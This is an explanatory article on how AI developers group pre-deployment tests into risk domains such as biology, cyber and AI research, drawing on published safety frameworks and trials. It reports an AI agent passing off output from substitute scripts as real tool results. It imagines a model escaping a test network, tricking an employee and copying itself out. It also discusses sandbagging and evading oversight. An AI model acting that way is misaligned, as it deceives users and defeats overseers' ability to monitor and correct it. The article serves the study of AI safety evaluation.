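# Risk domains in pre-deployment AI testing: why they are used and how the lists change

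## What a risk domain is and why tests are grouped this way

In pre-deployment testing, an AI developer, sometimes together with a government institute, examines a new model before the public can use it. These models are general-purpose, so the same system can draft letters, repair software and answer questions about chemistry. Testers want to know whether it could also help someone cause a disaster, or cause one without being asked. They run a separate set of tests for each area on a short list, such as biology, cyber and automated AI research, rather than looking for every conceivable disaster.

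Each of these headings is a risk domain, a group of related ways of causing serious harm that testers deal with together. In published documents called safety frameworks, developers list the domains they test and state what they will do when a model reaches a certain level of ability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, 11 other companies have followed, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on these documents.

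"Pre-deployment" has become a slightly narrow term for this testing. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates models at three stages (research, use by its own staff, and release to outsiders) and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

### One example, from worry to published report

Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help criminals shut down a hospital's computers. This risk belongs to the cyber domain. The developer begins with a threat model, which describes who could cause the harm, what steps they would take, and where an AI model would make a difference. The criminals might be a small gang with modest skills. They would have to find a flaw in the hospital's software, write a program that exploits it, get in, reach the machines that hold the patient records, and lock them for ransom. They could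 write the ransom note without help, but an AI model would make a difference in finding the flaw and writing the exploit, because the gang lacks the skill for those steps.

The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, a described level of ability at which it says stronger protections become necessary. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, works under the company's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026). Google analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and sets each threshold at "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to follow one. It calls these thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Since version 3.1 it has also set some lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for harm that is significant but less than severe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) has two levels in each domain, High and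 Critical. The hospital gang example fits OpenAI's High level for cyber, which a model reaches if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

An evaluation is a test, or a set of tests, that measures what a model can do or tends to do. For the hospital case, testers could build a mock network, plant flaws in it and count how often the model reaches the records. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the model's full ability. Here, testers would supply hacking tools, allow many attempts, improve the instructions and use a version of the model without trained refusals. Without enough elicitation, a low score could mean that either the model or the test was weak. If the model fails despite thorough elicitation, the developer can rule out the threshold, which means showing with enough confidence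 that the model is below it. When the evidence does not allow that, developers may act as if the model had reached the threshold.

Many thresholds refer to uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with a stated alternative. The size of the uplift depends a good deal on which alternative is used. Google compares with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline.

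Once a model has the ability, the developer turns to safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from that ability. It can train the model to refuse, monitor accounts, restrict access to vetted users, or protect the model's files from theft. It may then write a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the model is safe enough for a stated use. Finally, it includes the hospital tests in the cyber chapter of the system card, the report it publishes with the model.

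Real announcements follow the same sequence. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cyber. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the company tied the designation to stronger safeguards.

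The word "evaluation" covers several different procedures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts them by method and purpose in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, usually scored automatically, that testers can repeat on different models. In red-teaming, experts act as attackers. Red-teaming results are harder to compare than benchmark results, but the method is more likely to find a risk that nobody had thought of. A controlled trial measures how well people complete the steps of a dangerous task when one group has the model and another has only web search. The difference between the groups is called the uplift.

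The Frontier Model Forum separates tests of maximal capability from tests of safeguards. Testers run capability tests before the protections are in place, using every tool they have, to find the upper bound of what the model can do. They run safeguard tests on the protected model, mostly by trying different prompts. The mock hospital network could serve for both. Even for the upper bound, the Forum advises testers to picture a particular attacker rather than one with unlimited means, for instance a thief who has stolen the model's files but lacks the computing power to retrain it. It also notes that some safeguard tests belong to no domain, such as a search for a single trick that defeats all of a model's refusals, while others may check only whether the biology protections hold back information on new pathogens.

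### Why developers test by domain

Nobody could test all the uses of a general-purpose model. One alternative is to sort uses by setting, as the draft EU AI Act did with its list of "high-risk" applications. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023), which did much to shape the field, pointed out a gap in that approach. A model with sufficiently dangerous abilities can pose a risk even in a seemingly harmless setting, as when a customer-service assistant can also write exploits.

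So developers start from the worst harms and work backwards to the capabilities that could cause them. OpenAI limits its framework to "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It believes that only a limited number of capabilities could create new risks on that scale, and it fully tracks a domain only if it meets five published criteria. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), describes the typical framework as focused on a narrow subset of risks that are severe and irreversible.

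Developers keep the scores for each domain separate because a pooled score can hide a dangerous ability in one of them. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, 20 in each of five domains, and a model solves 10. If it solves two in every domain, it scores 10 per cent in each and 10 per cent overall. If all 10 are in cyber, it has solved half the tasks in that domain, but its overall score is still 10 per cent. A successor that solved every cyber task and no others would score only 20 per cent overall. Weakness in the other domains would not make its cyber ability less dangerous, because a gang that attacks hospitals needs no help with biology.

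Separate scores are less precise because each is based on fewer tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of their kind, solving 10 out of 100 is consistent with a true success rate between about 5 and 18 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). Solving 10 out of 20 is consistent with a rate between about 27 and 73 per cent. A developer who splits a test therefore needs more tasks in each part, which is one more reason to keep the list short.

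Writing those tasks takes people who know the subject. Knowing which step of a laboratory procedure beginners fail at, for example, generally takes a virologist rather than a software engineer. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, drew on discussions among the Forum's member firms and with the wider biosafety community. Much of the relevant knowledge about nuclear weapons is secret, so a company working only from public sources would have trouble even knowing whether its nuclear questions were the right ones. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological threats as a Research Category, its name for a domain it is still studying, rather than a Tracked Category, which has thresholds and safeguards. If a model turns out to have the relevant ability, OpenAI plans to heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government, "accounting for the complexity of classified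 information handling".

Developers must also prepare tests before the model exists, because it takes time to build a mock network or recruit volunteers for a trial, and they release models in quick succession. OpenAI gives its faster pace of release as a reason to rely on evaluations that it can run often, with slower and deeper checks from time to time. Shevlane and colleagues recommended testing weaker, earlier models to forecast how the next one would do, using tasks across a wide range of difficulty so that progress shows up well before a model becomes dangerous. Google similarly sets "alert thresholds" a little below its Critical Capability Levels to warn that a model might reach one of those levels before the next full assessment. None of this works for a domain that nobody named in advance, because a developer needs earlier scores to plot a trend.

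The safeguards that a test result triggers also depend on the domain. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes thresholds as signals that a model warrants deeper inspection and, in some cases, heightened safeguards. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the High level in biology and chemistry needs protection against theft and, before outsiders get access, protection against misuse. A model at High in cyber needs both of these and, for large-scale use inside OpenAI, safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. A model at High in AI self-improvement needs only security controls. The outside commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that only the cyber entry triggers safeguards against misalignment, and its author worries about where OpenAI set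 that threshold.

Google's security recommendations and the reasons for them also differ by domain, which a single danger score would not show. Google uses a scale from the research organisation RAND that rates how well a company protects a model's files. It recommends "level 2+", a standard meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals, for weapons, cyber and manipulation. For cyber, it argues that defenders can automate too, so the benefits of stricter security would not justify the harm to innovation. For manipulation, it cites the slower pace of the harm and society's own defences. It recommends level 3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research and level 4 for one that could replace a whole research team at similar cost.

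A fixed list also gives outsiders something to check a report against. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), which compares company frameworks with international risk-management standards, lists "predefined frontier risks" among the concrete mechanisms the frameworks introduced. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with entries for threat modelling, each kind of threshold, external testing and deliberate underperformance by the model. A reader can compare these headings with the framework to see which promised tests are missing, or which risks never had a heading. It is harder to judge whether the tests were any good. The blogger thezvi read all 217 pages of the report and complained in *Gemini 4 Argon* that he had no way to tell what some scores meant.

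### What the grouping costs

Some abilities don't fit in a single domain because they are useful in all of them. Google lists agency, tool use, reasoning and scientific understanding as cross-cutting capabilities that its assessors must also evaluate. A model that gets better at sticking to a long plan improves at cyberattacks, laboratory work and AI research at the same time, and testers may record this as three modest rises in separate domains instead of one large change.

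Combinations of capabilities raise a related problem. Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to involve several dangerous capabilities at once, and noted that the user, hired workers or another AI system can supply whatever the model lacks. A model might fall just short of the thresholds for both cyber and manipulation. A gang that used it to persuade a hospital employee to reveal a password would need much less hacking, yet the model would pass in both chapters of the report. OpenAI's framework covers one such combination. A model with strong cyber skills that could also act alone for long periods might get past OpenAI's own sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) and monitoring, which would compromise the company's ability to track every other risk.

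Other harms fall outside the list, some of them deliberately. Shevlane and colleagues left out structural risks, which depend on how AI interacts with society, politics and the economy, because testing a model reveals little about them. They also left out the harm models do by performing important jobs badly, because they thought ordinary accuracy tests would be enough for that. OpenAI's threshold of thousands of casualties excludes harms that hurt many people a little, which the company says other parts of its safety work address. The list also leaves out paths to disaster that nobody has imagined. Google derives its thresholds from foreseeable paths, and Shevlane and colleagues conceded that highly capable models in particular might find paths that people had not anticipated.

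Developers also tend to put more effort into the risks they list. The argument for this rests mostly on incentives, with little direct evidence, but it is hard to dismiss. A named domain gets a team, a budget and a chapter in the system card, while nobody may be responsible for noticing changes in an unnamed one. Shevlane and colleagues warned of overtrust, in which good results give a company a false sense of security and lead it to release a risky model. They also warned that training a model to pass the tests destroys the tests' value as a sign of risk, and compared this with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. OpenAI's Research Categories are a partial remedy because they allow a concern to be listed before anyone can measure it well. Google says that it keeps looking for further domains. Open-ended red-teaming also helps, but its results are hard to compare.

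### Harm, ability and conduct

Part of the trouble is that the lists mix different kinds of headings. "Chemical and biological weapons" refers to a harm, and covers any skill that helps someone produce such weapons. "Persuasion" refers to an ability, which people can use to sell insurance, help a smoker quit or spread lies before an election. "Loss of control" refers to the model's own conduct, such as evading oversight, which doesn't require a malicious user.

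The difference affects how a developer can lower the risk. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in his November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether somebody can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. He says that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can look inside it, and whether the developer is willing, or obliged, to hold it back (Amodei, 2026).

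The risk domain also affects what testers measure. OpenAI defines most of its domains by what a model is able to do, but it writes "ability and propensity" for two of its Research Categories. These are sandbagging, where a model performs differently under test than in real use, and the undermining of safeguards. The domain also affects elicitation, which means drawing out a model's abilities. Google reasons that outsiders may put far more effort into this than its own testers did for weapons or cyber, so those tests have to be conservative. It expects no other group to try significantly harder than Google itself for automated AI research, so it also accepts its own record of progress at speeding up research as evidence.

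Suppose that a model working on the mock hospital network breaks out of the test environment through a software flaw, gets a password from an employee with a plausible message, and copies itself to an outside server. If tests are grouped by ability, this belongs to the cyber and persuasion teams, but if they are grouped by conduct, it is a loss of control. If they are grouped by harm, it fits no domain until the model causes damage. Several teams could count the event, or each could leave it to the others. A developer who misclassified it as cyber misuse would respond with refusals and account bans, which do nothing when no user asked for the attack.

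Developers have handled the overlap differently. OpenAI attaches safeguards against misalignment to its cyber domain. In version 3.1, Google merged misalignment and AI research into one domain, defined by research capabilities or by "misaligned propensities". Listing only harms would be tidier, but misconduct would probably be added too late, after the damage had been identified. If the list covered only abilities, it would leave out who might do what to whom.

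### The list of May 2023

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* has 21 authors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and several universities and research organisations. It lists nine dangerous capabilities and describes the list as non-exhaustive. Most are useful for attack or influence. Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested, is included because it would help a misaligned model evade oversight.

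*An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), written for a general audience, distinguishes between a model having the capabilities to cause extreme harm and being prone to apply them. Capability tests address the first. For the second, the paper proposed "alignment evaluations", in which testers look for signs that a model pursues long-term goals nobody gave it, seeks power, resists being shut down, colludes with other AI systems against human interests, or gives in to malicious users. It also proposed, as a rule of thumb, that a model be treated as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned, so good behaviour in testing does not cancel a finding of dangerous capability.

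They expected alignment to be harder to test than capabilities. A tester can show that a model has an ability by getting it to use the ability once, but showing that a model will behave well requires assurance across a very wide range of situations. A model that says it has no objection to being shut down has given little evidence of what it would do with a real chance to prevent it, and a model that recognises a test could behave well only while being tested. A model inclined to hide its abilities also makes the capability test unreliable. To deal with this hiding, known as sandbagging, OpenAI's version 2 calls for a method of elicitation that overcomes it or, failing that, a cautious upper bound on the model's abilities.

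Some tests of this kind already existed in 2023. Before GPT-4 and Claude were widely released, ARC Evals, then part of the Alignment Research Center, had tested whether they could spread on their own. OpenAI and its outside red-teamers had tested GPT-4 on cyber operations and on buying certain chemicals. Google DeepMind was developing a game in which a model must get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

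Much of the list remains, though often under another name or at a lower rank. The table compares it with OpenAI's version 2 of April 2025 and Google's version 3.1 of April 2026. OpenAI's column may soon be out of date, because *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company was revising the document.

| Capability in the 2023 list | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 |
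|---|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Tracked Category | Critical Capability Level |
| Weapons acquisition | Tracked Category for biological and chemical; Research Category for nuclear and radiological | Critical and Tracked Capability Levels for all four kinds |
| AI development | Tracked Category (AI self-improvement) | Two Critical Capability Levels |
| Persuasion and manipulation | No heading | Critical Capability Level, marked exploratory |
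| Self-proliferation | Research Category (autonomous replication and adaptation) | No level of its own |
| Long-horizon planning | Research Category (long-range autonomy) | No level of its own; agency counts as cross-cutting |
| Deception | Part of the Research Category on undermining safeguards | Partly under the Tracked Capability Level for stealth |
| Situational awareness | No heading; sandbagging comes closest | Tracked Capability Level, together with stealth |
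| Political strategy | No heading | No heading |

Both companies keep weapons, cyber and AI development as full domains. Each has a fairly clear route from ability to mass harm, which makes a threshold easier to write. Political strategy is no longer a heading in either framework, and only Google keeps persuasion. Planning, deception and situational awareness matter mostly for what they add to other abilities, and the two companies place them differently in their frameworks.

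The 2023 paper kept the question of inclination apart from its list, but the companies' main risk documents now include it. Anthropic's current framework is version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) records updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and has a long chapter on misalignment in high-stakes settings. That chapter starts with a claim about capability, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. It then makes claims about inclination, including that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

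## From a question about weapons to a test: biology and chemistry

Before releasing a new model, a developer has to decide whether it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a biological or chemical weapon. The developer can't test this directly, because that would mean asking volunteers to build a weapon. Instead, testers use exam questions in place of laboratory work, harmless organisms in place of dangerous ones, and experts' estimates of how an attacker would fare. Each substitute makes the question easier to answer but leaves out part of what the developer wants to know.

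In The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), several specialists in biological risk point to Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that released sarin nerve gas on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. They worry that AI tools could make attacks easier for similar groups. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, explains in the same article that knowledge about bioweapons is hard to restrict because the information used to make them is also used to make antidotes and vaccines.

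### How three developers word the threshold

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each turned the question into written thresholds. OpenAI's wording in the table dates from April 2025, and the company was still rating models as High or Critical at the end of October 2026.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons (version 3.4, July 2026) | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | "significantly help" them to create or obtain, and deploy, weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
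| Anthropic, novel weapons (version 3.4, July 2026) | A well-resourced team | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise that is currently the primary barrier" |
| Google, uplift level 1 (version 3.1, April 2026) | "low to medium resourced actors" | "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| OpenAI, High (version 2, April 2025) | Novices, meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats" |
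| OpenAI, Critical (version 2, April 2025) | An expert, or no human at all | "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or complete the whole production cycle "without human intervention" |

Anthropic's non-novel threshold and OpenAI's High level both refer to someone with roughly an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic's wording covers creating and deploying the weapon, while OpenAI's covers only creating it. A model that helped only with production would meet OpenAI's definition but might not meet Anthropic's.

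Neither definition gives the share of novices who must succeed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* raises this objection to the High level, which could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. Google's definition avoids the problem by using expected harm, which ordinarily means the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. If a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, expected deaths would rise from 10 to 20 a year, even though nearly all would-be attackers still failed. Nobody can measure probabilities that small, so assessors have to estimate them from scenarios.

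The companies differ more about the most dangerous models. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns those with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. To reach it, a model would have to replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists for a team that might have millions of dollars and staff with recent PhDs from leading programmes. OpenAI's Critical level also covers a model that, once connected to laboratory equipment, could make a biological threat from start to finish by itself, even if the threat is already known and regulated.

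The two companies have also promised different responses. OpenAI commits to halting further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. At the novel threshold, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early. It recommends much tighter security across the industry, but says it can't commit to this unilaterally.

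### From an attacker to a score

Testers look for different things depending on the attacker they have in mind. A novice needs basic explanations and help when an experiment fails, while an expert would want new ideas. People in between are easy to overlook. OpenAI invited seven biosecurity experts to try ChatGPT agent, a product released in July 2025 that can browse the web and run code. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the experts expected it to be particularly useful to graduate students and to researchers from other disciplines who already had laboratory experience. These people fall between the novices in the High definition and the experts in the Critical one.

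Next, testers divide the path to an attack into stages. OpenAI uses five: ideation (forming a plan), acquisition (getting the materials), magnification (producing enough of the agent), formulation (preparing it) and release (using it). Failure at any stage stops the attack, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose a group has a 50 per cent chance at each stage. Its chance of completing all five is about 3 per cent. A model that raised each chance to 60 per cent would raise the total to about 8 per cent, roughly two and a half times as high, although no single test would show a dramatic change. If one stage remained impossible, the attack would still fail, however much the model helped with the other four.

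Real stages aren't independent in the way this calculation assumes. A skilled group does better at all of them, and an early mistake may not be noticed until the end. A fixed set of stages also limits the tests to a familiar route, so testers may miss a model that makes a different route possible.

Testers then focus on the points where lack of skill usually stops people. Much of the missing skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and rarely write down. OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific, a firm experienced in work on dangerous biological agents, to write questions that only someone with hands-on experience of a procedure could normally answer. A model that answers them correctly can put that knowledge into words, but its score doesn't measure whether the user can carry out the work or has the necessary money, equipment and patience.

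Testers also need a baseline against which to measure uplift. Google and OpenAI use fixed baselines, and for its novel threshold Anthropic gives the example of a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. A fixed baseline shows how small advances add up. If each new model gave 10 per cent more help than the last, a developer who compared each model only with its predecessor would never see a large step, yet after ten releases the help would have grown to about 2.6 times its original level. But a fixed baseline doesn't show how much one release adds when rival models already offer similar help. Google considers that separately, when it decides whether its safeguards are sufficient.

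Finally, testers choose a measure, which can be knowledge questions, long tasks, probing by experts or a trial with people. OpenAI's results for ChatGPT agent show how much the answer depends on the measure.

| Test of ChatGPT agent | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions with images | Average human score of 40% | Above the human average, but no higher than earlier models |
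| Correcting faulty laboratory protocols, 108 open-ended questions | Median expert 42%; expert consensus 54% | Below both |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80th-percentile PhD expert 63%; expert consensus 80% | Between the two |
| Advanced biology, 10 questions that required thorough literature searches | OpenAI's earlier model o3, 1.5 correct on average | 4 correct |
| Probing by outside specialists for help with novel threats | Published resources | No conversation rated Critical; no significant uplift in designing feasible new threats |

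The virology score alone would suggest that the model outperformed people, but the protocol score would suggest the opposite. Format may explain part of the gap, because OpenAI had changed the protocol questions from multiple choice to short answer, which made them harder and more realistic. Web access also makes the scores harder to interpret, because a model can score well by finding answers online that it couldn't work out itself.

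Long tasks reveal failures that don't show up when a model only answers questions. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio asked ChatGPT agent to use biological design software. The model couldn't install it, so it wrote substitute scripts and passed off their output as results from the real tool, which a novice might well have believed.

By November 2026, the tasks had become much longer. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test by Sequitur Research that simulated several weeks of laboratory work. GPT-6.2 Astra had to design an experiment on three harmless organisms, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which few novices would have. OpenAI had not yet decided what result would be worrying.

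Experts who probe a model can notice things that no answer key anticipates. The seven experts who tried ChatGPT agent gave it an average success rating of about 7.7 out of 10. They also found wrong details that could set semi-experienced people back by months and cost them thousands of dollars. But each expert spent only three to five hours with the model, far less than a determined attacker could, and other experts might have rated it differently.

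### Deciding what counts

A developer that sees a score before deciding what it would mean can easily explain it away. OpenAI therefore decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have reached a capability threshold, and calls these scores "indicative thresholds". How testers count the answers can still decide the result.

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations. It has the same weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model works) as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports Rosalind's results on a biological-risk test written with Gryphon Scientific. The model answered 78.3 per cent of the questions correctly, just short of the indicative 80 per cent threshold for High. OpenAI also calculated a score that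 counts every refusal as a correct answer, because safety training can make a model refuse questions it could answer. That score was 85.0 per cent, above the threshold.

Astra has the same weights as Rosalind but answered only 63.3 per cent of the same test correctly. It refused 29.2 per cent of the questions, while Rosalind refused 9.4 per cent, so Astra's raw score understated its capability. With refusals counted as correct, Rosalind exceeded the High line on three of four tests, and OpenAI rated it High rather than Critical.

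A model can cross the line on a test without reaching the capability threshold, since it could answer 80 per cent of the questions and still be unable to guide a novice through the work. OpenAI leaves it to its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, to judge whether a model has reached the threshold. The group looks at the scores and the quality of the tests, and can find that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for more research. It can therefore discount a faulty test, but an outsider with the same scores couldn't be sure of reaching the same decision. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations on safeguards.

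### A trial with 153 novices

Trials with people come closest to the original question, but they are rare. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial on laboratory work of this kind. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus that participants produced is common in gene therapy and does not cause disease.

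The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous exchanges) switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI models. Everyone worked without human guidance, and the people who judged the results didn't know who had used a model. The researchers registered their main outcome, completion of the three core tasks, before the trial.

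Four of the 77 participants with models completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The success rate with models was about a fifth lower, a ratio of 0.79, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times its level without them.

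There were so few completions that one more in the model group would have made the rates almost equal, and two more would have put that group ahead. With five completions in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13, or 17 per cent, to reach the usual 5 per cent level of significance on the researchers' one-sided test. If models doubled the success rate, the model group would have had only about ten completions on average, so the trial would probably have missed the effect. By a standard approximation, a trial would need at least 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling.

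Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, the core task completed most often, 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group. The difference was just short of significant overall, but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The model group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. The researchers tracked 22 steps across the four tasks that followed basic pipette training, and for 21 of those steps the completion rate was higher in the model group.

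To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is about an 85 per cent probability that models help at all. This result deserves less weight than a planned one because the researchers chose the method after the trial, when they already knew that few people had finished.

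Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture from the models, but the models often gave wrong answers in a task that required detailed work with genetic sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

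The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks, because 73 of the 77 people who had them did not finish. It is weak evidence about smaller effects, and weaker still about later models. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker might lack, but they had to work alone and stop after eight weeks, whereas an attacker might have help and more time.

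### Acting when nobody can rule out the risk

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, three weeks after Hong and colleagues had begun their trial and seven months before they published. OpenAI treated the model as High and activated the corresponding safeguards, although it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its previous models had already been close to the High threshold, and it reasoned that several minor advances could together push a model over it. The five-stage calculation somewhat supports this reasoning, since small gains at every stage can multiply into a large one.

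The trial and the decision put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Hong and colleagues started by assuming that models made no difference and looked for evidence strong enough to overturn that assumption. A developer that wants to rule out a threshold starts from the possibility that the model has reached it. Under version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic would act as though a model had passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently below it. An interval from 0.24 to 2.62 doesn't establish that models help novices, nor does it exclude a doubling of their success. In August 2026, OpenAI applied similar reasoning to cyber when it could not rule out the Critical level.

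Such caution hinders legitimate biologists, who ask many of the same questions as an attacker would. GPT-Rosalind-6, a more permissive model, partly addresses this problem. OpenAI gives it only to organisations that can show a legitimate purpose and control who uses it. OpenAI also requires qualified people to review the model's results before they inform experiments or important decisions. This arrangement helps large laboratories more than independent researchers with no institution to vouch for them.

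In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the threshold for non-novel weapons but not the one for novel weapons. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic maintains what it calls ASL-3 protections for models that reach the non-novel threshold. These include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who report ways around the defences, and measures against theft of the model. If Anthropic had found that the model also reached the novel threshold, protections of this strength would have extended to further uses.

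The finding on novel weapons is harder to support. A developer can treat a model as having reached the lower threshold out of caution, without proving anything about novices. But to conclude that the model is below the higher threshold, the developer needs evidence that it cannot do the work of a very small number of specialists, who are also the people best qualified to test it. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two leading pandemic scientists to draw out ideas for new threats from a version without safeguards, using short and open-ended prompts. Turner quotes their verdict that the model was weak at combining known concepts into new threats. OpenAI withheld the details because publishing them could be dangerous, which makes the evidence even harder for outsiders to assess.

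Developers are looking for safer ways to measure the same ability. In one of OpenAI's new tests, based on 21 unpublished results from experiments by seven academics, the model estimates how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. The model can't have read the answers, which removes one of the main weaknesses of knowledge questions. But the test is small, and skill at predicting ordinary experiments is only loosely related to skill at inventing weapons.

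This matters more with each generation of models. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI rated High only as a precaution, has the same biological rating as GPT-Rosalind-6, released 15 months later. Once every leading model is rated High, the rating no longer distinguishes between them, and the important decision becomes whether to rate a model Critical. At that level, developers have fewer people to compare a model with and less evidence they can publish.

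### Why some developers separated nuclear and radiological weapons

Developers at first tended to group all weapons of mass destruction together. In December 2023, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* had a single category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The four are similar in the harm they can do, but they have much less in common as subjects for a test.

In version 2, in April 2025, OpenAI kept biological and chemical threats as a Tracked Category and moved nuclear and radiological ones to a Research Category. It said that the expertise needed to build a working nuclear weapon is secret, and that advice from a model wouldn't remove the large physical obstacles, including access to fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI said it would still test whether its models refuse high-risk requests about building weapons. It planned to prioritise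 nuclear research over radiological research because the potential harm is greater.

The argument is stronger for nuclear weapons than for radiological ones. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so its maker doesn't need a bomb design or weapons-grade fissile material. OpenAI describes the two risks as related but distinct, and its published reasons are mostly about nuclear weapons.

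Anthropic still had joint thresholds in May 2025. The lower one, CBRN-3, concerned people with basic technical backgrounds, and CBRN-4 concerned moderately resourced state programmes. By July 2026, version 3.4 of its policy had replaced them with the two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had also changed the more capable attacker from a state programme to a well-funded team, saying it wanted to focus on the kinds of teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors. OpenAI's reasons for separating nuclear risk would also apply to Anthropic, but they may not have been Anthropic's reasons. The policy could still cover nuclear work under automated research, where Anthropic lists weapons development as one of the fields, but for now its evaluations in that domain cover only AI research.

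Google kept all four kinds of weapon together in version 3.1. Its definition makes this easier, because any of them could cause additional expected harm at a severe scale, and the wording doesn't require them to share a test or a type of attacker. Keeping them together also means that a nuclear or radiological scenario can trigger Google's safeguards through a formal threshold, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's weapons thresholds no longer allow. But a joint heading can let strong evidence about biology substitute for missing evidence about the rest. OpenAI's narrower category has a smaller version of the same problem. The company prioritizes biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and uses the results to rate chemical capability as well.

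## Persuasion: dropped by OpenAI, added by Google DeepMind

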